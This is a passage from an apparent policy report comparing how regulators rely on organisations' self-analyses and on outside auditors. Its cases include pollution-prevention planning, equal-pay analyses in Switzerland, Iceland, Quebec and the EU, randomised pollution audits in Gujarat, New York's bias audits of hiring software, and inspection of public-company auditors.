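Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in these states with plants elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect, using records on about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others and were more likely to change their production to use fewer toxic chemicals. The difference lasted about six years and then faded.

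This is much better evidence than the survey of Massachusetts facilities because it has a comparison group. It suggests that a duty to analyse can change conduct even if nobody has to act on the analysis. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the plants that changed would be those that did not expect a study to pay for itself but found savings once they had to look. This could also explain why the effect faded, since a plant can fix a leaking valve or replace a wasteful solvent only once, and after a few rounds the remaining projects probably cost more than they save. Plants in other states may also have caught up, or managers may have begun to copy the previous year's plan.

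States did not adopt the laws at random, and the states that adopted them might have reduced pollution anyway. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* approaches this problem by using differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes and what the programmes contained. It also finds that such programmes can affect toxic releases, and that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 did so too.

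The more serious weakness is the measure of pollution. Both studies rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which plants report their own releases, often as estimates. A plant that studies its chemicals may find releases it had overlooked, and so report more pollution even as it emits less. A plant under pressure to show progress might choose an estimation method that gives lower figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. To find out whether pollution actually fell, someone would have to measure it independently, as researchers did at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

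Still, the plants had less reason to misreport their figures than the banks did. The planning laws did not fine a plant for high releases or excuse it from inspection for low ones. Neighbours and journalists could read the register, which gave plants some motive to report low releases, but plants in every state had that motive.

### When self-policing is more than symbolic

Planning laws are mandatory for every plant above a certain size, but the EPA's policy of lower penalties for self-disclosure is voluntary, so a firm could announce that it polices itself and then do nothing more. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's 2010 article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examines when firms follow through. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to study whether a facility's compliance improved after it committed to self-policing.

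Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible because a firm that volunteers to avoid an imminent penalty may only want the official to go away, and the commitment itself achieves that. Regular inspection gives a firm a continuing reason to keep its promise. Facilities with a poor record were also less likely to follow through, which is discouraging for a regulator that hopes self-policing will reform the worst offenders.

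In a second article the following year, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted enforcement away from facilities that had disclosed violations. Those facilities still improved their compliance and environmental performance, so Toffel and Short judged that the facilities deserved the lighter treatment.

This is the best support in any of these fields for using a self-report to decide whom to inspect. But the facilities chose to come forward, and that choice may have been better evidence about their managers than about the effect of self-policing. Short and Toffel themselves concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement.

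### Reports that count and reports that don't

Danish wage earners and German banks were both under pressure to report a low number to regulators who could not examine everyone. The wage earners reported honestly because the tax authority already had the figure from their employers. Bank supervisors had no second figure for most borrowers. They eventually saw which firms defaulted, but it took years of pooled data to reveal the bias in the banks' reports. Trading risk falls between these cases because the outcome is known every day, so a large understatement would be hard to hide but a small one could go unnoticed.

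How a regulator uses an analysis seems to matter at least as much as its access to data. The clearest evidence is the German banks' own estimates, which were less biased when the same banks assessed loans where the estimates did not affect their capital. Similarly, under the planning laws, a plant gained almost nothing by writing a dishonest plan and might save money by writing a good one.

A regulator that receives good analyses will want to use them, perhaps to excuse some organisations from inspection, but doing so gives the others a reason to slant theirs. OFCCP's exemption offered this kind of reward for pay analyses, which have few of the safeguards found in tax or trading.

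Because Germany approved bank models slowly, the same banks produced some reports that counted and others that did not, at the same time. A regulator could create this split deliberately by requiring an analysis from every organisation but letting the result affect the burden of only a randomly chosen half. If that half reported noticeably better results than the rest, the regulator would know roughly how much the reward was distorting the reports, without rerunning any of the analyses.

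## Do equal-pay laws work better when they fix the method or require a reviewer?

OFCCP let contractors choose how to analyse their pay and never required an outsider to check the work. Other governments have been stricter about the method, the checking or both. Their laws also differ in who sees the result and what happens if it is bad.

| Law | Who chooses the method | Who checks | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
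|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, since 2020 | Employer, usually with the state's free tool | A reviewer the employer picks | Employees, and the public for listed companies and public bodies | Another analysis after four years |
| Iceland, 2018 to 2026 | A national standard sets the requirements | An accredited certification body | The certifier; the public sees who holds a certificate | No certificate, and possible daily fines |
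| Iceland, since September 2026 | Employer, within legal requirements | Directorate of Equality | The Directorate and employees | A dated plan to correct the gap |
| Quebec, general procedure | The law sets the steps, and a joint committee applies them at larger employers | Employees and the Pay Equity Commission | Employees | Higher pay for undervalued jobs |
| EU directive of 2023 | The law defines the figures, and the employer groups the jobs | Workers' representatives and a national authority | Employees, their representatives and the authority | A joint assessment of pay |

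### Switzerland's free tool and formal review

Since July 2020, Swiss employers with at least 100 employees have had to analyse their pay, have an independent reviewer check the analysis, and tell employees the result in writing. The government offers a free tool, Logib, which runs a regression on the payroll using factors such as education, position and the level of skill a job requires.

Employers may use a method other than Logib if it is scientifically sound and lawful. But about 85% of those that did an analysis used Logib, according to the federal justice office's official interim evaluation, *Zwischenbilanz der Umsetzung der Artikel 13a bis 13i des Gleichstellungsgesetzes (GlG)* (Bundesamt für Justiz, 2025). Most employers needed one to three working days, and three quarters spent less than 4,000 francs.

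A fixed model rules out some of the choices that made contractors' analyses hard to trust. An employer using Logib cannot split its workforce into ten small groups and test each separately. But the employer still has to grade every job, and those grades can determine the result.

In the survey behind the evaluation (Lanfranconi, Herrmann and colleagues, 2024, *Zwischenbilanz zum Vollzug von Art. 13a-13i GlG (Lohngleichheitsanalysen)*), someone at a manufacturer said that the company had received a "green" result, meaning no gender effect, after grading every woman in production one level below the men. The respondent thought that the women deserved at least the same grade as the men, since most of the women also cleaned the machines, and that correct grading would probably have turned the result red.

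Suppose the men in such a department earn 6,000 francs a month and the women 5,500. With equal grades, the women earn 8% less for the same work. If the company puts the women one grade lower, and one grade adds about 500 francs a month elsewhere in the company, Logib will attribute the whole difference to the grade. A regulator who reran Logib on the same file would get the same green result.

Experts told Lanfranconi and colleagues that some employers adjusted the grades until the result suited them, and that a few switched to another tool because they disliked the result from Logib. These accounts are second-hand, so they don't show how common either practice is.

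The required review would not catch it. A reviewer from an audit firm has to confirm that the employer did the analysis on time, that there is proof of a sound and lawful method, and that the analysis covers all employees, all parts of their pay and all the necessary data. The reviewer does not have to check whether the data are correct. If the employer used Logib, the reviewer can also skip checking the method, because the Federal Office for Gender Equality's *Instructions for the formal evaluation* treat the office's own declaration about the tool as sufficient.

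In the survey, 72.5% of reviewers said they always went beyond the law's requirements and checked the substance too, for example by comparing some entries with personnel files. Reviewers estimated that about 13% of analyses left out part of employees' pay and 10% left out some employees, although some reviewers may have counted only analyses that had faults. Employers usually redid a faulty analysis. The Swiss review therefore probably makes analyses more complete, but how much it does beyond that depends on the reviewer. About a third of the employers that hired a firm to do the analysis also hired it to do the review, which raises the usual worry about auditors who depend on their clients.

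### How many Swiss employers complied?

The Swiss law provides for no state checks or penalties. Of 6,028 employers covered, 2,404 answered the survey. Of these, 81% had met the duty to analyse, 68% the duty to have the analysis reviewed and 49% the duty to inform, while 45% had met all three.

The Bundesamt für Justiz suspects that only about a fifth of all covered employers met all three duties. The share would be 18% if only the 45% of the 2,404 survey respondents that complied fully, about 1,080 employers, had done so. That assumption is harsh, since 12 of the 15 non-respondents that researchers telephoned said they had at least done the analysis, though none gave any sign of having met all three duties. The true share is probably between 18% and 45%.

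Many employers did not know that the law also required a review and an announcement, but some knowingly ignored these duties. One manufacturer with a green result decided that 2,500 francs was too much for a review and risked going without one. A respondent at a financial company recalled that managers had discussed possible penalties before choosing to skip both the review and the announcement, and had gathered from others that many employers were doing the same.

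The law has no penalties, and its other incentives are weak. An employer whose analysis shows equal pay never has to repeat it, which is a small reward for a good result. The law is also due to expire in 2032, and many employers will probably have done only one analysis by then. Employees' representatives complained that it was unclear which results qualify for the exemption.

The reported results were very good. Lanfranconi and colleagues compare them with earlier studies, which used the same tolerance threshold of a 5% unexplained gap:

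| Source | Share of employers above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Employers' own answers | 1.2% |
| Reviewers' estimates | 3.4% |
| 260 state checks of government suppliers | 8.5% |
| Two studies of national wage data | About 19% and 25% |

The state found seven times as many employers above the threshold as reported being above it. Part of the difference may have legitimate causes. Employers could raise pay and rerun the analysis before reporting the results, and those with good results were more likely to answer the survey. The studies also covered different employers and years, and the two based on wage data included employers with as few as 50 staff. But the average unexplained gaps were much closer, at 3.3% in the survey and 4% in the state checks. That pattern would make sense if employers just above the threshold had adjusted their pay or their data until they passed.

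The threshold is also more lenient to small employers, because some studies count a gap as excessive only if it is statistically significantly above 5%. For example, two hypothetical companies have 100 and 600 employees, half of them women, and women in each earn 8% less than comparable men. If individual pay varies by about 12% around the model's predictions, the standard error of the gap is about 2.4 percentage points at the smaller company and 1 point at the larger. A conventional one-sided test would find the gap significantly above 5% about 35% of the time at the smaller company and about 92% of the time at the larger.

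Nobody yet knows whether the Swiss law has reduced pay gaps. The average gap across the economy fell from 18.0% in 2020 to 16.2% in 2022, while the share of it that statisticians could not explain rose slightly, from 47.8% to 48.2%. The unexplained gap fell from about 8.6 to 7.8 percentage points, but the private-sector gap also fell between those years for reasons that may be unrelated to the law. After analysing their pay, 85% of employers changed nothing. Of the 20 that admitted exceeding the threshold, 11 took some action.

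State checks seem to prompt some employers to analyse their pay. Swiss companies that sell to the federal government already had to respect equal pay, and officials checked some of them. The consultancy INFRAS interviewed 46 of these companies for its report *Wirkungen der Lohngleichheitskontrollen des Bundes*. About 40% had analysed their pay before the check, and 60% did so afterwards. Some also adjusted wages, often in their next annual pay review, according to the English version, *Impact of the Swiss Confederation's wage equality reviews*. The companies volunteered for the interviews, so they may have been more receptive than most.

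### Iceland required certification, then dropped it

Iceland gave the outside reviewer a larger role. From January 2018, employers with 25 or more workers had to obtain certification of their equal pay system and its implementation, according to *New Icelandic law on Equal Pay Certification entered into force* (2018), a notice by the Ministry of Social Affairs and Housing. An accredited body compared the system with ÍST 85, a national management standard, and issued a certificate valid for three years. From 2020, private employers with 25 to 49 workers could instead send documents to the Directorate of Equality, a state agency, for confirmation that their system met the law. The agency could impose daily fines on employers that had neither a certificate nor a confirmation (Directorate of Equality, *Equal pay confirmation*).

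The certificate covered how an employer set pay, not whether men and women earned the same on average. A hospital could score every job for responsibility, strain, skill and working conditions, pay according to the score, record its reasons for any exception, and still have a large average gap if men held most of the high-scoring jobs. An auditor who confirms that the hospital follows its criteria may not be able to tell whether those criteria undervalue nursing.

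By the end of 2024, just over 80% of the Icelandic employers covered had complied, and they employed nearly 90% of the workers covered, according to the justice ministry's legislative plan (Dómsmálaráðuneyti, *Áform um lagasetningu*, 2025). Compliance was far higher than in Switzerland, and the real gap is probably larger, because an Icelandic employer had to satisfy an outsider while a Swiss one only had to tick a box in a survey. Fines presumably helped, and the public list of certified employers may have too.

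There is less evidence that certification reduced pay gaps. In a draft bill, *Frumvarp til laga um breytingar á lögum um jafna stöðu* (Dómsmálaráðherra, 2025), the justice minister wrote that Iceland's gap had narrowed steadily since 2018, though new measurements suggested that it might be widening again. Certification covered most of the workforce, so this trend has no obvious comparison group. In government surveys from 2019 to 2023, certified employers were generally satisfied. They said that certification had increased trust in how they set pay, and most had used their pay analyses to improve the system. These employers had spent money on certification, which may have biased them in its favour, but they also complained that it was expensive and needlessly complicated, especially for small employers.

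The complaints led parliament to abolish certification. A government efficiency group had proposed keeping it but exempting smaller employers and replacing the yearly outside audit with one every three years. The group expected its proposals to save the public sector 1.5 billion krónur between 2026 and 2030, and business considerably more. The Iceland Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, ranked the abolition among the parliamentary session's most economically beneficial measures. BSRB, a federation of public-sector unions, did not oppose the abolition, although it had earlier called certification a very important step because it made employers show for the first time that they paid equally for work of equal value.

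Since 1 September 2026, employers with 50 or more workers have had to send the Directorate of Equality a job classification, a pay analysis and, where necessary, a plan for correcting the pay gap. They must do this every three years and show employees the results, according to the Directorate's *New Requirements for Reporting on the Gender Pay Gap* (2026). The minister's draft included an electronic check that each submission met the legal requirements. It also let the Directorate demand more information, with daily fines for employers that did not provide it.

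Iceland has thus replaced a compulsory audit with a self-analysis that goes to both the regulator and the workforce. The Directorate can now compare hundreds of employers, and might notice that one industry consistently grades women's jobs lower. However, an electronic check that a file is complete does not show whether the employer graded its jobs fairly. Whether unfair grading is found may depend largely on how often the Directorate asks further questions.

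### Why a Quebec court rejected employers' earlier programmes

Iceland's employers don't have to report under the new law until their old certificates expire, so an outsider's earlier examination can replace a new analysis for up to three years. Quebec was more generous in the 1990s and accepted programmes that employers had designed themselves.

Quebec's Pay Equity Act of 1996 covers different jobs of equal value. An employer might compare its secretaries, who are mostly women, with its technicians, who are mostly men. It must weigh the qualifications, responsibility, effort and working conditions of each job, and raise the pay of women's jobs that it has undervalued. Employers with 100 or more employees normally do this through a committee with at least two thirds of its seats held by employees' representatives. They must also post the results so that staff can comment.

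Chapter IX of the Act exempted employers from the general procedure if they had completed or begun their own pay programme before the Act passed and the Pay Equity Commission approved it. The employer reported on the programme to the Commission, which applied a shorter set of conditions. The Quebec government, a very large employer, relied on this chapter, and unions challenged it in court.

In January 2004, Justice Carole Julien of the Quebec Superior Court ruled that Chapter IX violated the right to equality in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The government argued in effect that an earlier programme could achieve the same end as the general procedure, but Julien found that the two did not offer equivalent protection. Under the general procedure, employers had to look for sex bias in how they valued jobs, and employees took part and received information. An employer could have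 completed an earlier programme without any of this. If the Commission approved that programme, the discrimination the Act was supposed to remove might continue. Women at these employers would have weaker protection than other women only because of what their employer had done before the Act.

Under the ruling, a government can still accept an organisation's earlier analysis, but only if the analysis comes with safeguards as good as those it replaces. Good faith or a similar purpose is not enough. OFCCP's exemption would have met part of this test, because officials could examine the contractor's data and reasoning. But contractors' employees had no say in the analysis and no right to see it.

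A second ruling, in 2018, concerned the five-yearly reviews of pay equity that Quebec had introduced in 2009. An employer that found a new gap had to correct it from then on, but did not have to make up for underpayment since the last review or state when the gap had appeared. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada struck down these rules, partly because employees who did not know when a gap began could not effectively challenge how the employer had dealt with it.

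### The EU's 5% trigger

The European Union's Directive 2023/970 leaves the first calculation to the employer but involves workers' representatives if the figures look bad. Employers with at least 250 workers must report their pay gaps by 7 June 2027 and then every year. Those with 150 to 249 must report by the same date and then every three years, and those with 100 to 149 start in 2031.

The employer reports the gender pay gap for each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. If the gap in average pay is at least 5% in any category, the employer must justify it by objective, gender-neutral criteria. If it can't, and doesn't correct the difference within six months, it must carry out a joint pay assessment with the workers' representatives. They examine the reasons for the gap and agree on how to remove it.

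Logib, the Swiss tool, first subtracts everything that the employer's grades and other data can explain, then checks whether a gap remains. The directive instead starts from the plain gap in average pay between women and men within a category, and the employer has to defend any explanation. An employer could still hide a gap by putting women in a lower category, but under the directive it is expected to form the categories using objective criteria and, where national law provides, to work with the workers' representatives in doing so.

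A fixed 5% trigger can flag small categories by chance. Suppose ten men and ten women do the same job, their pay typically varies by 8% for innocent reasons, and there is no underlying difference between the sexes. Their averages would still differ by 5% or more about 16% of the time. With 100 men and 100 women, this would almost never happen. A significance test, by contrast, misses real gaps in small groups. The directive's approach seems better as a first screen, since an employer with an innocent explanation can give it, whereas a gap the test misses may never come up again.

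The directive also requires member states to have an authority that monitors compliance and to set penalties that deter violations, as the Bundesamt für Justiz emphasises in its comparison with Swiss law. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Poland and Malta had enacted parts of it by the end of 2025. The first reports are not due until June 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how often the joint assessments uncover pay gaps that employers had explained away.

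### What employees can check

Employees can test whether the grades in a pay analysis describe the work people actually do, which neither Logib nor the Swiss review examines. A regulator can rerun a regression, but it would rarely know, as colleagues would, that the women in a production department also clean the machines. Employees are also present at every workplace all year, which no inspectorate could manage.

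Swiss law lets employers choose a union or a staff committee as the reviewer, but few do. In the survey, audit firms reviewed 87% of the analyses, staff representatives 1.6% and unions 0.7%. Even where representatives take part, they may not check much. At one manufacturer, the staff committee saw the results before the company announced them but did not check the data.

Swiss banks have a more serious arrangement, in which unions and the employers' association run a joint body that awards a seal to banks whose analyses pass. An approved outside expert does the analysis, a separate inspection company reviews it, and a committee of union and employer members receives the method, the number of employees covered and the size of the gap. Elsewhere, representatives have used publicity. By February 2024 the union federation Travail.Suisse had examined documents from 187 companies and placed those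 companies on a public "white list" of employers that had complied.

Employees can't check much of a pay analysis if their employer shares few details. Most Swiss employers that informed their staff said they had done the analysis and gave a general result, such as "no pay inequality". Only about a quarter gave the average or unexplained gap. An individual right to ask for figures does not seem to solve this. Germany gives this right to workers at companies with more than 200 employees, but only 4% of those surveyed for an official evaluation in 2023 had used it. Employees who ask on their own can be seen as troublemakers, which is a good reason to give the right to their representatives as well.

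However, representatives have their own interests. A union that negotiated the existing pay scales may be reluctant to find fault with them, and one with mostly male members may not want women's raises to come out of the same budget as men's. Few staff committees employ a statistician, so they can more easily question the grades than notice that a test was too weak to find a gap. Their check therefore complements a regulator's but does not replace it.

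Employers object mainly to the cost and to what they see as pointless work. A Swiss school authority complained that it knew the result in advance because the canton sets its teachers' salaries by a fixed table. A construction company said that its workers did not care about the subject. Another employer, whose result showed a small gap, kept quiet about it because the figures were out of date and a newer internal analysis looked better. The school authority has the strongest objection, because the fixed table leaves it little room to pay two teachers differently for the same job. The last employer's reason is weaker, since it could have published both results.

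Liability is a more serious objection, as it was for the American contractors that claimed privilege. The directive makes equal-pay lawsuits easier to win, so some employers may prefer categories and explanations that reveal as little as possible. Employers must report to an authority and justify large gaps, which limits that temptation but does not remove it.

Privacy is a problem in small groups. If a category contains only one woman, the average salary for women in that category is her salary. The directive lets member states restrict such figures to workers' representatives, the labour inspectorate or the national equality body. Representatives can then advise her on a possible claim without telling her what individual colleagues earn.

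## Can outside auditors do the testing for the regulator?

A regulator with too few inspectors can make organisations hire private auditors. But the organisation usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no audit market that worked differently. They cite Griffin and Tang, who found that a credit rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team on its business side.

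### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested whether auditors become more honest when someone other than the plant they audit chooses, pays and checks them. They ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with its pollution control board, which regulates about 20,000 plants.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The rules were strict on paper. Each four-person team had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for only three years in a row. An audit firm could lose its certificate for filing false reports, and a plant could have its water and electricity cut off if it filed no report.

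Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. The board gave the reports only a cursory review.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them stayed in the usual system. The other 233, chosen at random, had audits on new terms:

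- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

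Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants in the usual system. The table shows the share of airborne-particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New terms | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit and the colleges' repeat readings did not, so the bunching can't be explained by plants carefully controlling their emissions. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure.

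Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut these false reports by about 80%. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these same firms reported more pollution at the plants on the new terms, so the result cannot be explained by higher pay attracting better auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants on the new terms was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because they released less into the water. Part of this difference came from a few very dirty plants in the usual system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the worst polluters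 had the most reason to expect the board to act on an accurate audit. The board threatened to close plants or cut off their power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

### Which parts of the reform could other regulators copy?

The experiment had too few plants to test each change separately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of 2010, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the figures. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would still win clients.

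This matters because only half of the reform is easy to copy. A government could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund in almost any field, although a financial auditor might need several years with a client to learn its books. The other half, repeat readings and pay for accuracy, works only where a second person can measure the same quantity soon after the auditor does.

Even with pollution, one mismatch between readings proves little, because emissions vary from day to day. Suppose honest readings taken ten days apart typically differ by one standard deviation. A single pair of readings would not reveal an auditor that understates pollution by 0.3 standard deviations, the average understatement in the usual system. Over 100 independent pairs, chance would typically move the average difference by only 0.1 standard deviations, so the bias would be detectable.

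A pay analysis has no quantity that a second person can measure to check the first. Two honest analysts can disagree about the same payroll, so a regulator could not base auditors' pay on how closely their results matched. The experiment is strong evidence for reforming audits of things that people can measure twice, but it does not show whether random assignment and independent payment would be enough for other audits.

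### New York's bias audits

New York City requires outside audits of software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), in force since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

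The auditor calculates a rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the rate is the share it selects. If it gives them scores, the rate is the share who score above the median. The auditor then compares each group with the group that did best:

impact ratio = group's rate / highest group's rate

If a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 150 women (24%), the women's impact ratio is 0.8. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might sue under discrimination law.

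Anyone with the applicant data could repeat this calculation, but it can miss bias. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and women score a quarter of a standard deviation lower on average. About 55% of men and 45% of women will score above the median, so the published audit would show a ratio of 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it will interview about 6.3% of the men and 3.7% of the women, a ratio of 0.60.

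Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports, by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In 83%, the data lacked the sex or race of some applicants, which can hide a low ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.9. But if the tool also rejected 100 applicants who did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio would be 0.45. Under worst-case assumptions like this, 70% of the ratios the researchers examined could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest.

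An auditor may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. When there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, and some auditors used scores from a random number generator, which show nothing about how the tool treats real applicants. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

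### Employers that posted no audit

An employer also has considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgment. A recruiter who sees a score of 62 beside a CV might say the score was one of several considerations, and nobody outside the company could easily show that it mattered more than the others.

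In a 2024 study of 391 employers, Lucas Wright and colleagues found only 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They called the result "null compliance", because an employer with no posted audit might be breaking the law, have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or have no tool. Some employers had stopped using such tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

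In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Employers with bad results had the most reason to decide that the law did not cover them, so this figure does not show that hiring tools are usually fair. The same selection problem would have made it hard to draw conclusions from contractors that volunteered for OFCCP's exemption.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 information line, and 75% never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a working line would have had limited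 value, because applicants who receive no notice may never know that software rejected them.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some of which concerned the auditor's independence or the data. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither here. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison is not evidence about employers that hadn't.

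Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to improve its handling of complaints and its reviews of audits, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The recommendation to create that process was probably the most important, given how little applicants can see. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so might gain from stricter enforcement.

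The department got a new commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions. His AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

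A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will require employers to tell applicants and employees about a tool but will not require a bias audit, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026) in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when an employer is accused of discrimination. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, but also to show courts only the results that help them.

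### Why audits drift towards paperwork

New York's auditors must at least calculate how different groups fare. Other audits look less directly at the conduct they are supposed to assess. In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits tend to shift from examining an activity to examining the organisation's own system for controlling it. He was writing after British governments had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities.

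Suppose an auditor has to assess a hospital's surgery. The auditor cannot easily judge whether surgeons operated on the right patients, and reviewing hundreds of cases would be expensive. It is much easier to confirm that the hospital has a committee that reviews operations, meets every month and keeps minutes. Once the hospital knows that the auditor checks the committee, it can produce excellent minutes while the surgeons carry on as before. Power called this decoupling. Or the surgeons may change how they work to suit the records, perhaps by avoiding difficult patients, which he called colonisation.

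Equal-pay audits show a similar tendency. Iceland's certifiers examined how an employer set pay, and Swiss reviewers do not have to check whether the payroll data are correct.

Examining controls can still be sensible. If one in 1,000 of a bank's payments is fraudulent, an auditor who examines 100 at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing a fraudulent one. If the bank's software is supposed to block any payment without two approvals, the auditor can learn more by submitting a payment with one approval and seeing whether it goes through. Only reading the approval policy would be the kind of audit Power criticised. He relied more on history and examples than on measurement, so his argument explains why audits might become like this but not how often they do.

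### The expectation gap

People who read an audit report often assume that the auditor tested more than it did. Accountants call this the expectation gap. A financial auditor offers reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to influence the people who use the accounts. For a company with $200 million in profit, the auditor might set that threshold at $10 million. An employee could then steal $4 million undetected even if the auditor followed every standard, which would surprise a shareholder who thought the audit ruled out fraud.

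In 1993 the accounting scholar Brenda Porter distinguished three causes of this gap. Readers may expect something no auditor could reasonably provide, the standards may require too little, or auditors may not meet the standards.

New York's bias audits seem to have all of these problems. When the law took effect, some news outlets reported that employers would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, which impact ratios cannot do. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group in the public version of the audit. Clearer explanations would help with such misunderstandings, but only a rule change would make auditors test for age or disability bias, or measure scoring tools at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Careless work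 by auditors is a separate problem, and fixing it requires someone to inspect the auditors.

### Inspecting the auditors

The United States began inspecting the auditors of public companies after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides who may audit these companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Its inspectors read the working papers from some of an accounting firm's audits to see whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinions.

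The oversight board reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. The drop from 2023 to 2024 may also partly reflect which audits it chose.

Better evidence comes from foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges. The oversight board also regulates their auditors, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. In a 2016 article, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. He found no such differences before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries' auditors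 had always differed. The measures are indirect, but they suggest that the prospect of inspection improves audits even when the client chooses and pays the auditor.

However, the inspectors mostly examine the auditor's file, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again. A well-documented file can support a wrong opinion, so Power's criticism could apply to inspectors too. Auditors who know which audits will be inspected may also prepare for the inspection. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, agreed to pay $50 million after its staff, among other misconduct, obtained the oversight board's confidential list of planned inspections. Some of them used the list to revise working papers for audits they had already finished.

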